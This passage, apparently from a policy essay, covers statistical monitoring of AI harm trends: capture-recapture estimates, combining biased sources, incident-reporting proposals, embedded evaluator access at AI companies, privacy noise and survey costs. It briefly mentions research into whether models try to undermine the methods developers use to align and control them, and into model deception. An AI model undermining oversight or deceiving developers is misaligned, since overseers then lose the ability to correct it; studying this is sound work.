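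The estimate can also be too high. Two lists that cover different countries will have few incidents in common, however complete each one is. Poor matching has the same effect. If analysts failed to recognise 10 of the 40 shared incidents because the lists described them differently, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would be a poor pair for this method because both depend on news coverage. Pairing a news-based list with police or hospital records would be better, though a case serious enough to reach a hospital may also be more likely to reach the press.

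### Combining sources with different biases

Agreement between two sources is more convincing when they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that harm has risen. A source shows a rise 80% of the time when harm has risen, and 30% of the time when it hasn't, because publicity or extra searching can also increase its count. If this source shows a rise, the probability of a real one goes from 50% to 73%. If a second source of the same quality also shows a rise, the probability goes up to 88% if its errors are unrelated to the first's, but stays at 73% if it draws on the same stories and always agrees with the first.

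Both of Stanford HAI's sources show a sharp increase in incidents, but more news coverage of AI could have increased both counts, so the second source adds little evidence of a real trend.

For voice-clone fraud, a regulator could compare the survey, the sample of cases that investigators check, and complaints to the police. If complaints rose by half while the other two stayed flat, the most likely explanation would be a change in reporting. If all three rose, the regulator could be much more confident that the fraud had increased, because publicity is unlikely to affect them all equally.

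Combining sources can also make a count so complete that changes in reporting barely affect it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator, mostly through one central system but also through at least ten others. But adding a source creates a measurement break, so analysts should also keep a separate series for the original sources.

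### What existing proposals ask for

Proposals for AI monitoring have mostly called for more reports and more consistent ones. An early example is *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It recommended combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It also recommended a standard classification, an independent agency to investigate serious incidents, and automatic recording like an aircraft's flight recorder. Dixon and Frase warned that US states had adopted a list of serious medical incidents in different ways, which made it hard to build a national dataset or identify trends.

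Wei and Heim drew on nine US industries, including nuclear power and aviation. They set out seven choices for the designers of a reporting system:

- whether its aim is learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- which types of incident it covers
- whether it includes near misses and hazards as well as harms
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

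Counting near misses can greatly increase statistical power. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a harm that averages 4 cases a year would come with 1,200 near misses a year, and counting those would reduce the smallest detectable rise from about 300% to about 12%. But a count of near misses is a good guide to harm only if the ratio of near misses to harms stays the same and people keep reporting the same share of them.

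Voluntary reporting may not be very stable. The US confidential reporting system for aviation has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined a similar system for trains, and some later withdrew. In a system that small, a few companies joining or leaving could change the number of reports enough to look like a trend.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closest to the six steps above. For the report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. Participants asked for baselines, "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and a plan for what to do when monitoring finds something unusual. One complained that uncertainty in monitoring is "in fact, ignored". Another said that incident monitoring depends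 too much on news coverage.

Rao and colleagues list problems and open questions rather than requirements, and neither Wei and Heim's seven choices nor the CSET recommendations include a requirement for statistical power. Such a requirement could be a single sentence, such as "the program must have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise within a year". If incidents are independent and the program compares two years, meeting it would take about 78 reports in the first year. The requirement would also help with NIST's open question about how often to monitor, because a program with 20 reports a year would have to collect them for about four years before each comparison.

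### What outside assessors may see and publish

Companies hold the best data on use and on many harms, so outsiders need them to publish figures or give access to the data. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) suggest that governments request totals such as the number of users and the amount of use by sector, region and purpose. Those totals would supply the exposure figures that most trend claims lack.

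Access began to expand in October 2026, when Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

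Those redactions can be extensive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers can learn what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. If an assessment of a harm trend had similar redactions, outsiders couldn't recalculate the trend.

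OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

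Critics say OpenAI promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said in December that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo can at least make such complaints in public, because OpenAI agreed to let it explain the limits on its work.

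These arrangements probably won't let anyone check a trend in harm to users. A six-week visit covers too little time, unless the assessors can also examine comparable older data. The OpenAI pilots described by Apollo and Transluce cover model behavior in training, testing and internal use, which may provide little evidence about fraud or suicide among users. METR's access at Anthropic is the most promising, but it would help only if METR's work extends to usage data and METR can publish the figures.

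Assessors could make a company's trend claims much easier to trust without publishing any conversations. For each period, the company would release the number of conversations it searched, the number flagged and the classifier's error rates. The assessors would confirm that the definition and sampling had stayed the same and, whenever the company replaced its classifier, would run the old one on new data. This could still become normal practice, because no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges.

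### Whether detecting trends is the right goal

Some ecologists think programs built to detect trends are often a poor use of money. Nichols and Williams (2006), in *Monitoring for conservation*, object to waiting for a statistically significant decline before acting. The wait can last years, the significance threshold is arbitrary, and managers don't learn how to reverse a decline by detecting it. They add that calls for "more study" can be a way to delay a difficult decision. They want monitoring to test predictions about what different actions would achieve.

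North American wildlife agencies have set duck-hunting rules this way since 1995. They began with four models of how hunting and breeding affect the number of mallards, and gave each a weight of 25%. Every spring they compare a new aerial count with each model's prediction and give more weight to the models that did well. They choose the year's hunting rules based on the updated weights and the current number of ducks and ponds, without having to wait for a significant decline.

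A regulator could test the payment hold in the same way. Suppose banks try it on 1,000 randomly chosen high-risk customers, of whom about 20 would normally lose money to phone scams in a year. One model predicts that the hold will halve the number of victims to 10, and the other predicts no effect. If 12 customers lose money, a result 5.4 times as likely under the first model, that model's weight rises from 50% to 84%. The usual two-sided test wouldn't reject the no-effect model (p ≈ 0.08), but 84% could be enough to justify extending a cheap safeguard.

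Nichols and Williams are right that a decision should come first, and their argument is a reason not to use a 5% significance level as the automatic trigger for the hold. The regulator should set the trigger by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss. Their approach still needs enough data, though. If the trial had only 100 customers and one lost money, the weight on the first model would rise only from 50% to 58%. They also accept that general monitoring revealed unexpected declines in British farmland birds, and that it may be justified where people know too little to form hypotheses. Many AI harms are new enough for that exception to apply.

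Incident databases also have uses that don't depend on counting. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database to see how companies and lawmakers responded. Only 48 had a report that the database's editors had tagged as a response. When a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system, the incident often drew few or no formal responses. Deepfake incidents with no known developer seemed to create the most demand for new laws.

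Richards and colleagues say that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and they treat the patterns in them as insights into the recorded cases. Those insights are a good reason to keep the database even if it can't measure a trend. If editors labelled each entry with how they found it, analysts comparing years could leave out entries from special searches, such as Atherton's search of the Kosovo press.

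Privacy is a more serious limit. Conversations can contain medical or financial details, and even a log without names can help someone identify a user. Checking a trend requires only totals, and companies can add random noise to these totals to protect people further. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 would hardly affect a count that averages 1,000, which already has a standard deviation of about 32, but it would more than triple the standard deviation of a count that averages 10. Strong privacy protection can therefore remove most of a published count's power to detect a trend in rare harms, and assessors may have to examine the exact figures inside the company.

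Participants in the NIST workshops also named cost as a barrier, especially when people have to review cases. But detecting a change in voice-clone fraud could cost about $150,000, enough for two surveys of 3,800 people each at $20 an interview. By comparison, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

Survey costs rise quickly for rarer harms. To detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% in the share of adults who lost money to cloned voices, the regulator would need about 39,000 people per wave, or roughly $1.6 million for two waves. It can find this out before spending the money by calculating the minimum detectable change. A regulator that can't afford the larger survey could look for a better data source or test the hold directly, instead of paying for a small survey that would probably detect no change even if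 one had occurred.
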